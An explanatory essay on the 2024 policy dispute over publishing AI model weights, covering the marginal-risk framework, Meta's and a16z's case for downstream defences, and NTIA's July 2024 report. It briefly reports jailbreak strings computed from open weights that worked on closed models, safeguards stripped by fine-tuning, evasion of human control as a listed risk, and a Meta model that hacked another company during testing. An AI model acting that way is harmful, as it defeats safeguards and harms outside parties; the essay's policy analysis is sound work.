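# The 2024 case for open AI model weights: marginal risk, downstream defences and the NTIA report

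## The dispute over released weights and the marginal risk framework of February 2024

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion are both built on such models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine its output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights, code to run them and a powerful enough computer can use the model. In 2023 and 2024, researchers, companies and the US government disagreed over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of the most capable models, and over how much evidence of danger would justify a rule against it.

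The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an app or a programming interface. That developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, with or without the code and training data. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as staged release or downloads for approved researchers only.

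Open release cannot be undone. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that weights fit in fairly small files, usually under 256 gigabytes, which people can pass on without trace. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to selected researchers, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and anyone who wants to use the model to cause harm has no reason to update.

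*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that set open-weight models apart. Access is broader, although running a large model still takes skill and computing power. Users can customise the model more, by compressing it or fine-tuning it (training it further to change its behaviour), and fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to an outside firm. The developer cannot recall the weights and, by default, does not see what anyone does with them. The same properties create both benefits and dangers. For example, local use protects the hospital's records but also hides a fraudster's requests.

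### The case for restriction

Seger and colleagues accept that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, and they do not claim that existing models were already too risky. They worry about models they expected soon, which might help non-experts obtain biological weapons or help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. They argue that developers should withhold the weights of some of these models, at least at first.

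Part of the argument is that users can easily remove safeguards. A user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Running or altering a finished model also costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest Llama 2 model, while a user could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that caused those models to comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

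The rest depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it often helps defenders, since attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway, a patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates spread the patch. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, expect each of these reasons to be weaker for AI models. Developers have a poor understanding of how the models work internally, so fixes tend to be partial. A safety update to a model also often removes something the user could do before, whereas a software patch protects the user who installs it. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ from model to model.

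Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can obtain many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as research access and outside audits. They want risk assessments before any release, with testers who can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Where the stakes are high, they want governments to enforce such measures through liability, licensing or fines. They concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold off competitors. A model restriction is a rule that limits who may obtain weights or whether a developer may publish them.

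President Joe Biden took up the question in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Its three examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards. The order placed no limit on publishing weights. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks, the benefits and possible rules.

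### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on 27 February 2024, in time for that consultation. They argue that analysts should judge open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline such as closed models or web search. A language model may give accurate facts about a dangerous virus, but if Wikipedia gives the same facts, the model adds little risk. They draw on threat modelling in computer security for their procedure.

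1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people behind it, their resources and their method. A lone hacker and a state agency would use the same model differently.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. Fraudsters were sending spear-phishing emails, which they tailor to the victim, long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Some are technical, such as spam filters, and others legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
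4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, a point that Meta also pressed. Generated abuse images, by contrast, may arrive in such numbers that they overwhelm the police. If the baseline is a closed model, the analyst also has to count the ways in which users break closed safeguards.
5. Judge how easily defenders can deal with the new risk, by improving old defences or building new ones, perhaps with the help of open-weight models.
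6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

An invented example shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose attackers attempt a fraud 1,000 times a year and a defence stops 95% of the attempts, so 50 succeed. An open-weight model then makes the fraud cheaper, and attempts triple. If the defence still stops 95%, 150 succeed.

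| Invented case | Attempts | Share stopped | Successes | Added to the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | |
| After release, same defence | 3,000 | 95% | 150 | 100 |
| After release, better defence | 3,000 | 98% | 60 | 10 |

The marginal harm is 100 successful frauds if defences stay the same and 10 if they adapt. To keep the total at 50, the defence would have to stop about 98.3% of attempts, because the share that gets through must fall by the same factor as attempts rise. The figure of 10 also assumes that the release prompted the improvement in defence. If defenders would have reached 98% anyway, the baseline is 20 successes and the release has added 40. Counting successes works well for fraud, where each case does roughly as much damage as the last, but poorly for pandemics, where a single success could cause all the harm.

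### Seven studies against the six steps

For each of seven kinds of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues graded one earlier study on every step. They found six of the seven studies incomplete. The grades below follow the reasons they give for each study.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
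| Cyberattack (malware) | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological weapons | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning fraud | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Intimate images | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child abuse images | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

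Four of the studies contain no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell (2023), on spear phishing, did not examine whether emails written by a model get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but writing may be a small part of the total cost, since a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and evade the platforms' moderators. Gopal and colleagues (2023) described how an untrained person might obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but did not compare this with what the same person could find online or consider controls on raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA.

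Two studies partly addressed marginal risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) discussed how openness affects the misuse of voice cloning but made little direct comparison with closed models. Lakatos (2023) linked the growth of online "undressing" services to open-weight image models but did not compare these models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

Thiel and colleagues (2023) provided the complete analysis, which covered computer-generated child abuse images. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analysed. They showed that most of the generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and described the added harms, including new images of existing victims and more work for investigators. They also reviewed the available defences, such as watermarks and cleaner training data, and the shortcomings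 of each.

The result of six out of seven is less striking than it sounds, because Kapoor and colleagues chose one study per threat and did not require that it compare open-weight models with anything else. They therefore graded some studies on a question those studies were not designed to answer. The clearest case is malware, where they graded a short passage by Seger and colleagues, whose paper covers many risks and looks mainly to future models. The grade shows that the passage does not establish a marginal risk from the models available at the time, which Seger and colleagues had not tried to do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that being incomplete does not make a study flawed, only insufficient on its own to demonstrate added risk.

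### Software flaws and intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues then applied all six steps to two threats, in what they call preliminary analyses.

The first is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. Attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders must cover them all. They also already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open-weight models to automate the search. Closed models were not clearly safer either, because security engineers routinely look for flaws too, and a developer watching the requests could not easily tell which ones came from criminals. To illustrate, the researchers gave a piece of vulnerable code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, and both spotted the flaw.

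Defenders could also use the same models. Researchers had used a language model to extend the reach of a widely used fuzzer, and Google was using models to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. This conclusion applies only to finding flaws, and they say that writing malware needs its own analysis.

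The second threat is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Before open-weight models, too, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler face-swapping methods. Open-weight image models made it easier to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once a user shared the result, others could produce more images without any skill. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but users of open-weight models could easily bypass the safeguards. By 2024, several documented incidents had clearly harmed the victims.

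Kapoor and colleagues judged it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, because many ran on a MacBook or an iPhone. They thought it feasible to act against models tailored for the purpose and against the images on large platforms, though the images could still spread through anonymous and encrypted channels. They rated the marginal risk as considerable.

Despite this second verdict, they did not call for restricting weights. A restriction would have come too late for image models already in circulation, but not for the next model. Seger and colleagues report that after users disabled the filter on its first Stable Diffusion model, Stability AI removed inappropriate material from the training data of later releases. A determined user may be able to fine-tune the ability to generate such material back in, but that takes data, computing power and skill, whereas disabling the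 filter had only required deleting one line of code. How well both verdicts have held up since 2024 depends on the later evidence on defences.

### Weak points of the framework

A lack of evidence for added risk does not show that releasing a model's weights is safe. The most convincing evidence for the fourth step is a record of real incidents, which builds up only after release, when open weights can no longer be recalled. Kapoor and colleagues could call the marginal risk of intimate images considerable because they had two years of misuse to draw on. With a closed model, a government can wait for such a record and then have the developer shut off access. Tests before release, of the kind Seger and colleagues propose, could supply part of the evidence earlier. The framework has room for these tests but gives no guidance on what to do while the evidence is still missing.

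Many of the paper's authors answered that question in a filing to NTIA on 27 March 2024. They accepted that concern about misuse was warranted but argued that substantive requirements for developers should rest on substantial empirical evidence (Stanford HAI, 2024). This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. One can defend that choice by citing the benefits of openness, but it does not follow from the six steps. Someone who gave more weight to irreversibility could use the same steps and put the burden on the developer.

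The choice of baseline is a further problem for marginal risk. The idea spread quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in its favour, but that agreement did not settle what to measure risk against. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines and ask only that the analyst state which one is used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which supports the concept, notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whose. If it includes competitors' future models, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

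A baseline that moves with each release can also hide growth in the total harm. Suppose a fraud succeeds 50 times a year and five successive releases each add 10 successes. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before it, but together they double the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing open-weight models with earlier open-weight models a slippery slope, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect for the same reason. Measuring the absolute increase from a fixed baseline would avoid this. Researchers still use the concept of marginal risk despite this criticism. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) weigh openness against its marginal risks, but add that pre-release tests should have stricter warning levels for open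 weights because the developer can do little after release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of release against its risks, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. It covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also show that defenders, such as image-model developers and social media platforms, need to work together, but it gives them no means or motive to do so. In the invented fraud, this third limit matters because the estimate of 10 extra successes, rather than 100, assumes that someone improves the defence.

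They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over from humans, which they call speculative. The executive order had listed the evasion of human control among its three examples, so on that point the framework covered less than the president had asked about. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

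The project page, Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), lists 25 authors from 16 organisations. Most are academics. Others worked at Meta, which publishes the Llama models, at Hugging Face and GitHub, which host open models and code, and at Mozilla AI. Those employers had a stake in open release, although the authors state that the views are their own. Readers can check the reasons given for the seven studies' grades against the originals. The affiliations deserve more attention when weighing the judgement of how much evidence a government should demand before it acts, because that judgement is harder to check.

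The signatories of the filing to NTIA considered intimate images and child abuse material probably the most severe marginal risks, but even for these they wrote that "the best choke points here may lie downstream of model weights". Downstream defences stop harm after release and outside the model, for example by filtering email or removing images from a platform. In July 2024 NTIA, using its own definition of marginal risk, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Meta and the investment firm a16z had already argued for downstream defences in much stronger terms.

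## Meta and a16z: stop harmful use, not release

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 language model in 2023, so it had a direct interest in NTIA's consultation. In its filing of March 2024, Meta urged NTIA to keep limits on open models to a minimum and to direct policy at how people use AI. When NTIA asked which risks of widely available weights were the most severe, Meta named the risk that the United States would restrict them while other countries did not. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually called a16z, similarly argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Several arguments support this view, and some are much stronger than others.

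### Phishing and the point of intervention

Meta borrowed the idea of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, and compared open models first with older technology and then with closed models. Its example for the first comparison was phishing, in which a deceptive email tricks someone into giving away a password or installing malicious code. A model may help criminals write more and better emails, but Meta argued that an email does no harm until its recipient acts on it.

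Defenders can therefore work at that later point. Filters, which may use language models, can catch the message. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, and if an attacker cannot copy that proof, as with a hardware key, a stolen password is of little use. These defences work the same way whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model wrote the email, so Meta concluded that limiting access to models was the wrong remedy.

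The argument is convincing about where to put the defence. Meta also suggested that language models do not necessarily increase the risk, but that does not follow. As in the invented fraud case, more attempts against an unchanged defence mean more victims. Meta's conclusion holds only if defences improve as attempts multiply, or if they make the number of attempts irrelevant. A hardware key comes close to making the number irrelevant for stolen passwords, but it does not stop a fraudster from persuading an employee to pay a false invoice.

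Other misuses resemble phishing to different degrees.

| Misuse | What still has to happen after the model's output | Who can interrupt it | Can anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The recipient acts on the email | Email providers, employers | Often |
| Voice-cloning fraud | The victim believes the call and sends money | Banks, the victim | Sometimes |
| Attack on a software flaw | The attacker reaches a system that still has the flaw | Software makers, system operators | Partly; stolen data stays stolen |
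| Intimate images | Nothing, or the maker shares the image | Platforms, once someone shares it | Rarely |
| Biological weapons | The attacker obtains materials, makes the agent and releases it | Suppliers, police, health services | No |

Intimate images fit the argument worst. Someone can make one on a laptop without the cooperation of the victim or any company, and a platform can act only if the image reaches it. Biological weapons are harder to classify. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill after getting advice from a model, so defenders have more places to intervene than they do with phishing. But they can tolerate far fewer failures. An email filter is useful even if it lets through one message in a hundred, but a control on pandemic pathogens with the same failure rate could be disastrous.

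Meta did not always rely on downstream defences. Its filing explained that it had published only a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, its audio generation model, and had given access to a small group of researchers, because it was concerned about voice impersonation and other abuse. Voice-cloning fraud works in nearly the same way as phishing, since the victim has to believe the call and act on it, yet Meta held back the model while researchers worked on safety measures. That was reasonable, but it meant limiting access to a model because of how people might misuse it.

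### Leaks, jailbreaks and what Meta conceded

Meta wrote that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones and called their security an illusion. It argued that thieves or employees can take the weights, a developer can release them by accident, and users can get around the safeguards on a programming interface (known as jailbreaking). If a closed model leaked, only its developer would know enough about it to help limit the harm.

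Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for releasing model weights openly in a July 2024 essay published alongside a new generation of Llama models. TIME reported that he thought most technology companies were far from secure enough to stop China from stealing their models. He argued that closing models would therefore give a few large companies and America's adversaries access to them, while startups and universities went without. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's answer to theft was "to just give it to them for free".

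Miotti's reply does not address part of the argument. If China will get the weights anyway, keeping them closed disadvantages other users and gains little against China. But this holds only for attackers who can steal weights. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication also gives the model to fraudsters, stalkers and small criminal groups that could never have broken into a leading laboratory.

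Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty. Meta's evidence that closed models' safeguards are weak included jailbreak strings that Andy Zou and colleagues had computed from the weights of open models. Some of the weakness Meta attributed to closed models therefore came from other models being open. The developer of a closed model can also block a jailbreak once it becomes known.

Meta conceded that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer "can't issue patches", as it could for ordinary software. It said a capable and determined adversary could overcome any method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It also accepted that offering a model through an interface lets the developer check outputs and vet users, and that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". It thought it might be appropriate to release some very advanced models to researchers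 first.

It argued that outside scrutiny would help fix these weaknesses. A criminal who finds a flaw in a closed model will not report it, whereas Meta had received dozens of bug reports and requests from developers after releasing Llama 2 and used them to improve the next generation. This helps people who want a safe model and will switch to the new version, but it does not protect against someone who keeps the old one because of its flaws.

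### More compute for the defenders

Zuckerberg's 2024 essay went further, arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep less powerful criminals in check. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg turned this into a general rule that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". They would run the same models on more computing power, and in some cases would also have more advanced models.

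Early access to a model helps defenders only if it comes soon enough, they use it, and they can fix the flaws they find. Suppose a government agency receives a model eight weeks before its developer publishes the weights. The agency takes two weeks to find a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker takes three weeks to write a patch, and the hospitals take twelve weeks to install it. The last hospital is protected after 17 weeks. Attackers download the weights in week 8, find the same flaw within a week and can attack from week 9, so some hospitals remain exposed for eight weeks.

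More computing power might halve the agency's search time, which would cut the exposure from eight weeks to seven. Halving the installation time would cut the exposure to two weeks. The defenders' advantage in computing power speeds up only the search, and most of the delay in this example comes after that.

The 2026 essay deals with part of this problem. Zuckerberg proposed that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help secure critical infrastructure. In 2024 he had relied on everyone having similar models, and this proposal adds a head start for the state. The length of that head start is less clear. Zuckerberg warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, but he also accepted that the government might need a period of advantage and that more time could sometimes lead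 to safer solutions. Defenders also have a head start whenever the best models are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months. If a leading developer publishes its best model, that lag disappears for that model, and defenders have only the early access they were able to arrange.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected to the 2024 version, saying that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Chaudhry expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power. In such a state, people may need protection from the institution with the most computing power. Chaudhry also said that attacks and disinformation would do more damage in countries with young institutions and few resources. A hospital in such a country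 gains little from Western governments and companies owning more chips than the gang attacking it, because its safety depends more on the resources it can call on than on defenders' total resources.

Miotti objected that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. Zuckerberg answers with thought experiments in his 2026 essay. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better. Likewise, if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, everyone's systems would become safer. Courts, however, have a judge and a procedure that gives each side time to answer. Software at least has something comparable, since a patch removes the flaw for anyone who installs it. Zuckerberg does not extend the thought experiment to biology, where Miotti's point is strongest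 because a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to reach patients.

The essay is more cautious about biology and relies on other arguments. Zuckerberg called for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents. He argued that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risks in their models, governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to approve new treatments faster. He expected controlling materials to be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful cases began to appear, he thought the strategy should change.

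The proposal on materials sensibly applies the phishing argument to biology, but the historical argument is weaker. Attacks may have been rare because few people wanted to carry them out, or because few of those who did had the skill. If skill was the obstacle, the rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to the risk from a model that supplies it. Waiting for harmful cases is also much riskier with open weights, because a developer that later changes its strategy cannot recall them. Open weights also limit Zuckerberg's further proposal, that laboratories help the police identify people who misuse their systems. This can work for models that a laboratory hosts, but not for a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

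### a16z's rule: regulate use, not development

The a16z case is more legal than technical. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, set it out most fully in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not prescribe how to make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and the sharing of intimate images already apply to people who use AI. Perault wanted governments to spend more on enforcing them, for example by training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. In its roadmap for federal legislation, a16z also proposed that the Justice Department and other agencies look for gaps in existing law, and that any new law to fill them should focus on marginal risk.

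In California, a16z had already opposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. TIME reported that the bill would have limited what companies such as Meta could release openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That December, Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, welcomed the veto in a Fortune commentary and called for policy based on marginal risk (Casado, 2024).

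Casado credited the idea of marginal risk to leading academics but changed its meaning. Kapoor and colleagues count an increase in an existing harm as marginal risk. Casado set a much higher bar, defining it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Intimate images, for example, are hardly a new class of harm, yet Kapoor and colleagues rated their marginal risk as considerable. Casado did not mention these images, and wrote that discussion of marginal risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. The firm has not kept to his stricter definition. Perault later summarised Casado's piece as a call for policy wherever there is additional risk.

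In January 2026 a16z returned to the subject in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a discussion between Casado, Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer. Ramaswamy compared AI models to malware. Writing malicious code is not in itself a crime in the United States, because security testers use the same techniques, but sending it out to break into other people's computers is. Casado added that lawmakers cannot regulate the development of AI well because every definition of AI soon becomes outdated. Perault raised the counterexample that governments regulate how companies make cars and run airlines. Casado answered that governments regulate a computer once someone puts it in an aircraft, so the rules depend on where people use it.

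The malware comparison fits training a model better than publishing one. Publication is a separate step between development and use, so a government could restrict it without telling researchers what they may build. Publication is also easier to define than AI, because a developer either has or has not made the weights available for download. The government would still have to decide which models to cover. Meta had criticised the usual criterion, a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because smaller fine-tuned models may become just as dangerous.

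Another weakness of penalties after the fact is that they mainly deter people whom the police can identify, whom a court can reach and who have something to lose. They deter a hostile state or a suicidal attacker much less, and no sentence or fine can undo a pandemic. Perault answered this objection in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a discussion from around autumn 2025, by saying that the legal system generally punishes people after they act, and that people would be alarmed if the state predicted who might commit a crime and acted against them beforehand. Perault also doubted that rules on development would prevent the harms, and was sure that they would burden startups.

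This reply is weak where the possible harm is catastrophic. Testing a model before release is less like surveillance of a suspect than like testing a drug before sale, which governments require because compensation comes too late for the patients. Perault's doubt about effectiveness is a better argument, though its strength depends on the particular rule. The firm does not treat its position as absolute. Asked whether future breakthroughs might make rules on use inadequate, Perault called that "conceivable" and said that existing law was probably not where policy would end. Casado accepted in January 2026 that an uncontainable development might justify new rules, but insisted that nobody had shown such a risk. Ramaswamy thought that society has to deal with risks as they emerge, because people are bad at imagining them in advance. That is good advice for most fraud, but if an irreversible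 release contributes to mass deaths, the risk may emerge too late for anyone to act on it.

By 2026 a16z was putting more weight on competition with China. Casado estimated that about 80% of the startups seeking investment that used an open model had chosen a Chinese one. He said this was partly because legal uncertainty discouraged American companies from releasing strong open models. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, defended open models in an interview that July, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), as critical for security, innovation and competition. In April, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) had summarised his argument that American laboratories could never have kept their secrets from China because they employ so many Chinese nationals. An employee's nationality is not evidence of theft, so this argument about leaks is weaker than Meta's. But Chinese open models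 do limit what an American restriction could achieve, since attackers could download those instead.

### What Meta released, and who benefits

Meta became more cautious about open releases after 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported on a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that he expected superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, to raise new safety concerns. Over the following year Meta released some models openly and kept others proprietary, and it did not release the weights of its leading model, Muse Spark.

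On the day of the 2026 essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Meta trained them by distillation, meaning that they learned from a larger model, Muse Spark. Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Until it does, Meta is opening its weaker models and keeping its strongest closed, which is close to what Seger and colleagues recommended for high-risk models. Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. Meta therefore accepts that someone should decide, model by model, whether release is safe. It disagrees with supporters of restriction largely about whether the government should have a part in that decision.

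Critics found the essay's timing awkward. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier, and CNN reported that this happened during testing. A rule that covers only harmful use handles such a case poorly, because the harm came from the developer's own work and involved no malicious user.

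Meta has commercial reasons for its position. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. Open models also put financial pressure on those competitors and could make Meta's technology a standard that no rival controls. That matters to Meta because it has long resented Apple's power over its apps. In 2026 Zuckerberg also defended distillation from other companies' models, which helps developers whose models trail the leaders, as Meta's recent ones had. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that supports open models, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024 that companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest.

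a16z's interest comes from investing in startups. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes open tools as cheap to access and easy to modify, which lowers costs for the companies it invests in. Perault argues that the firm's ten-year funds also give it a reason to want safe products, since scandals would damage the market. That is plausible for common harms such as fraud, but a rare catastrophe might never affect a particular fund's returns. Meta and a16z are not fully independent of each other. Perault worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019, and Marc Andreessen, the firm's other founder, has sat on Meta's board for years, as Masnick (2026) noted in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

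## The NTIA report of July 2024: monitor now, restrict later if needed

NTIA opened its consultation in February 2024, held two public events and received 332 comments. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July. The report concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting weights at that time nor promising never to restrict them. It recommended that the government monitor specific risks and prepare to act on them. A fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day gave more weight to the first conclusion and presented the recommendations as support for open models.

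NTIA gave two main reasons for waiting. Models were changing too quickly for anyone to say whether open weights would add more risk or more benefit. A ban would also have cut off a source of evidence, because researchers learn about models partly by examining published weights. NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, but thought phishing might be the most significant part of it in the near term.

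### Three conditions for a marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose a baseline, whereas NTIA set three baselines and counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all of them.

1. The risk is greater from open-weight dual-use foundation models than from closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
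3. Future open-weight models would add it to the risk from weights that developers have already released.

Read strictly, the second condition excludes the models people use to make intimate images, so a restriction that followed NTIA's definition would have missed those models. NTIA noted that they have far fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that no open-weight text-to-image model above that size existed. It still discussed the images, a harm whose marginal risk Kapoor and colleagues had rated as considerable.

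NTIA acknowledged that size is a poor guide to what a model can do. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA suggested that the government also look at training data, computing power, measured performance on particular tasks and other features.

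The third condition has a practical basis, because nobody can recall published weights and a restriction therefore reduces risk only if it stops models that are more dangerous than those already available. But the condition also lets the baseline rise with each release, as in the earlier fraud example. In a hypothetical case where the risk from existing open models has an index of 100 and each new release raises it by 5%, the index goes to 105, then 110.25, and reaches about 163 after ten releases, although no single step looks large. A regulator who blocks only releases that add at least 10% would never block any of them, while one who had set a fixed limit of 125 at the start would block the fifth, which would take the index to about 128.

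NTIA partly addressed this problem by warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. Developers therefore cannot use the third condition as an excuse, but NTIA did not explain how a regulator should apply the condition and the warning together. A model as dangerous as its predecessors has no marginal risk under the third condition, even if releasing it is unwise.

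### What each option would cost

NTIA compared three policies and saw serious costs in each.

| Option | What the government might do | Main benefit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban publication, control exports, require licences or staged release | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states | Slower safety research; talent and investment move abroad; little effect if other countries publish |
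| Monitor | Test models, track indicators of risk, build the ability to respond | Allows targeted action later while open release continues | Public spending; burdens on companies, especially small ones; possible exposure of trade secrets |
| Promote openness | Leave developers alone, or support them with subsidies and procurement | Least regulation; wider access for researchers and small firms | Less ability to understand new risks or reduce them; possibly more misuse |

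Some commenters also raised a legal objection to restrictions, arguing that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software. NTIA left that question to later legal analysis.

NTIA's decision to monitor makes sense if the government can learn something useful while it waits and can still act on what it learns. The agency itself warned that monitoring done badly could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

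### The monitoring cycle and the policymaking runway

The cycle has three steps. In the first, the government collects evidence through research, audits and tests, and compels disclosure where appropriate. NTIA wanted the government to test closed models in particular, because open-weight models tend to reach the same capabilities later. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which open-weight models developers should test before release. In the second step, officials compare the evidence with thresholds. NTIA proposed a portfolio of risks, each with a set of possible responses and one or more indicators that have their own thresholds. In the third step, officials consider those responses if an indicator crosses its threshold.

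NTIA thought that the best way to reduce a risk would often be to act downstream of the weights, for example through better phishing filters, content moderation or restrictions on physical materials. Meta had argued much the same in its filing, but NTIA wanted officials to decide this risk by risk and to keep the option of restricting weights where downstream defences would not be enough.

The time available for this depends on the period between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it, which NTIA called the policymaking runway. Restrictions work best during that period. NTIA did not estimate its length, but others now measure it regularly.

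Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first public closed model to match each open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag in cyber capabilities is longer on one measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

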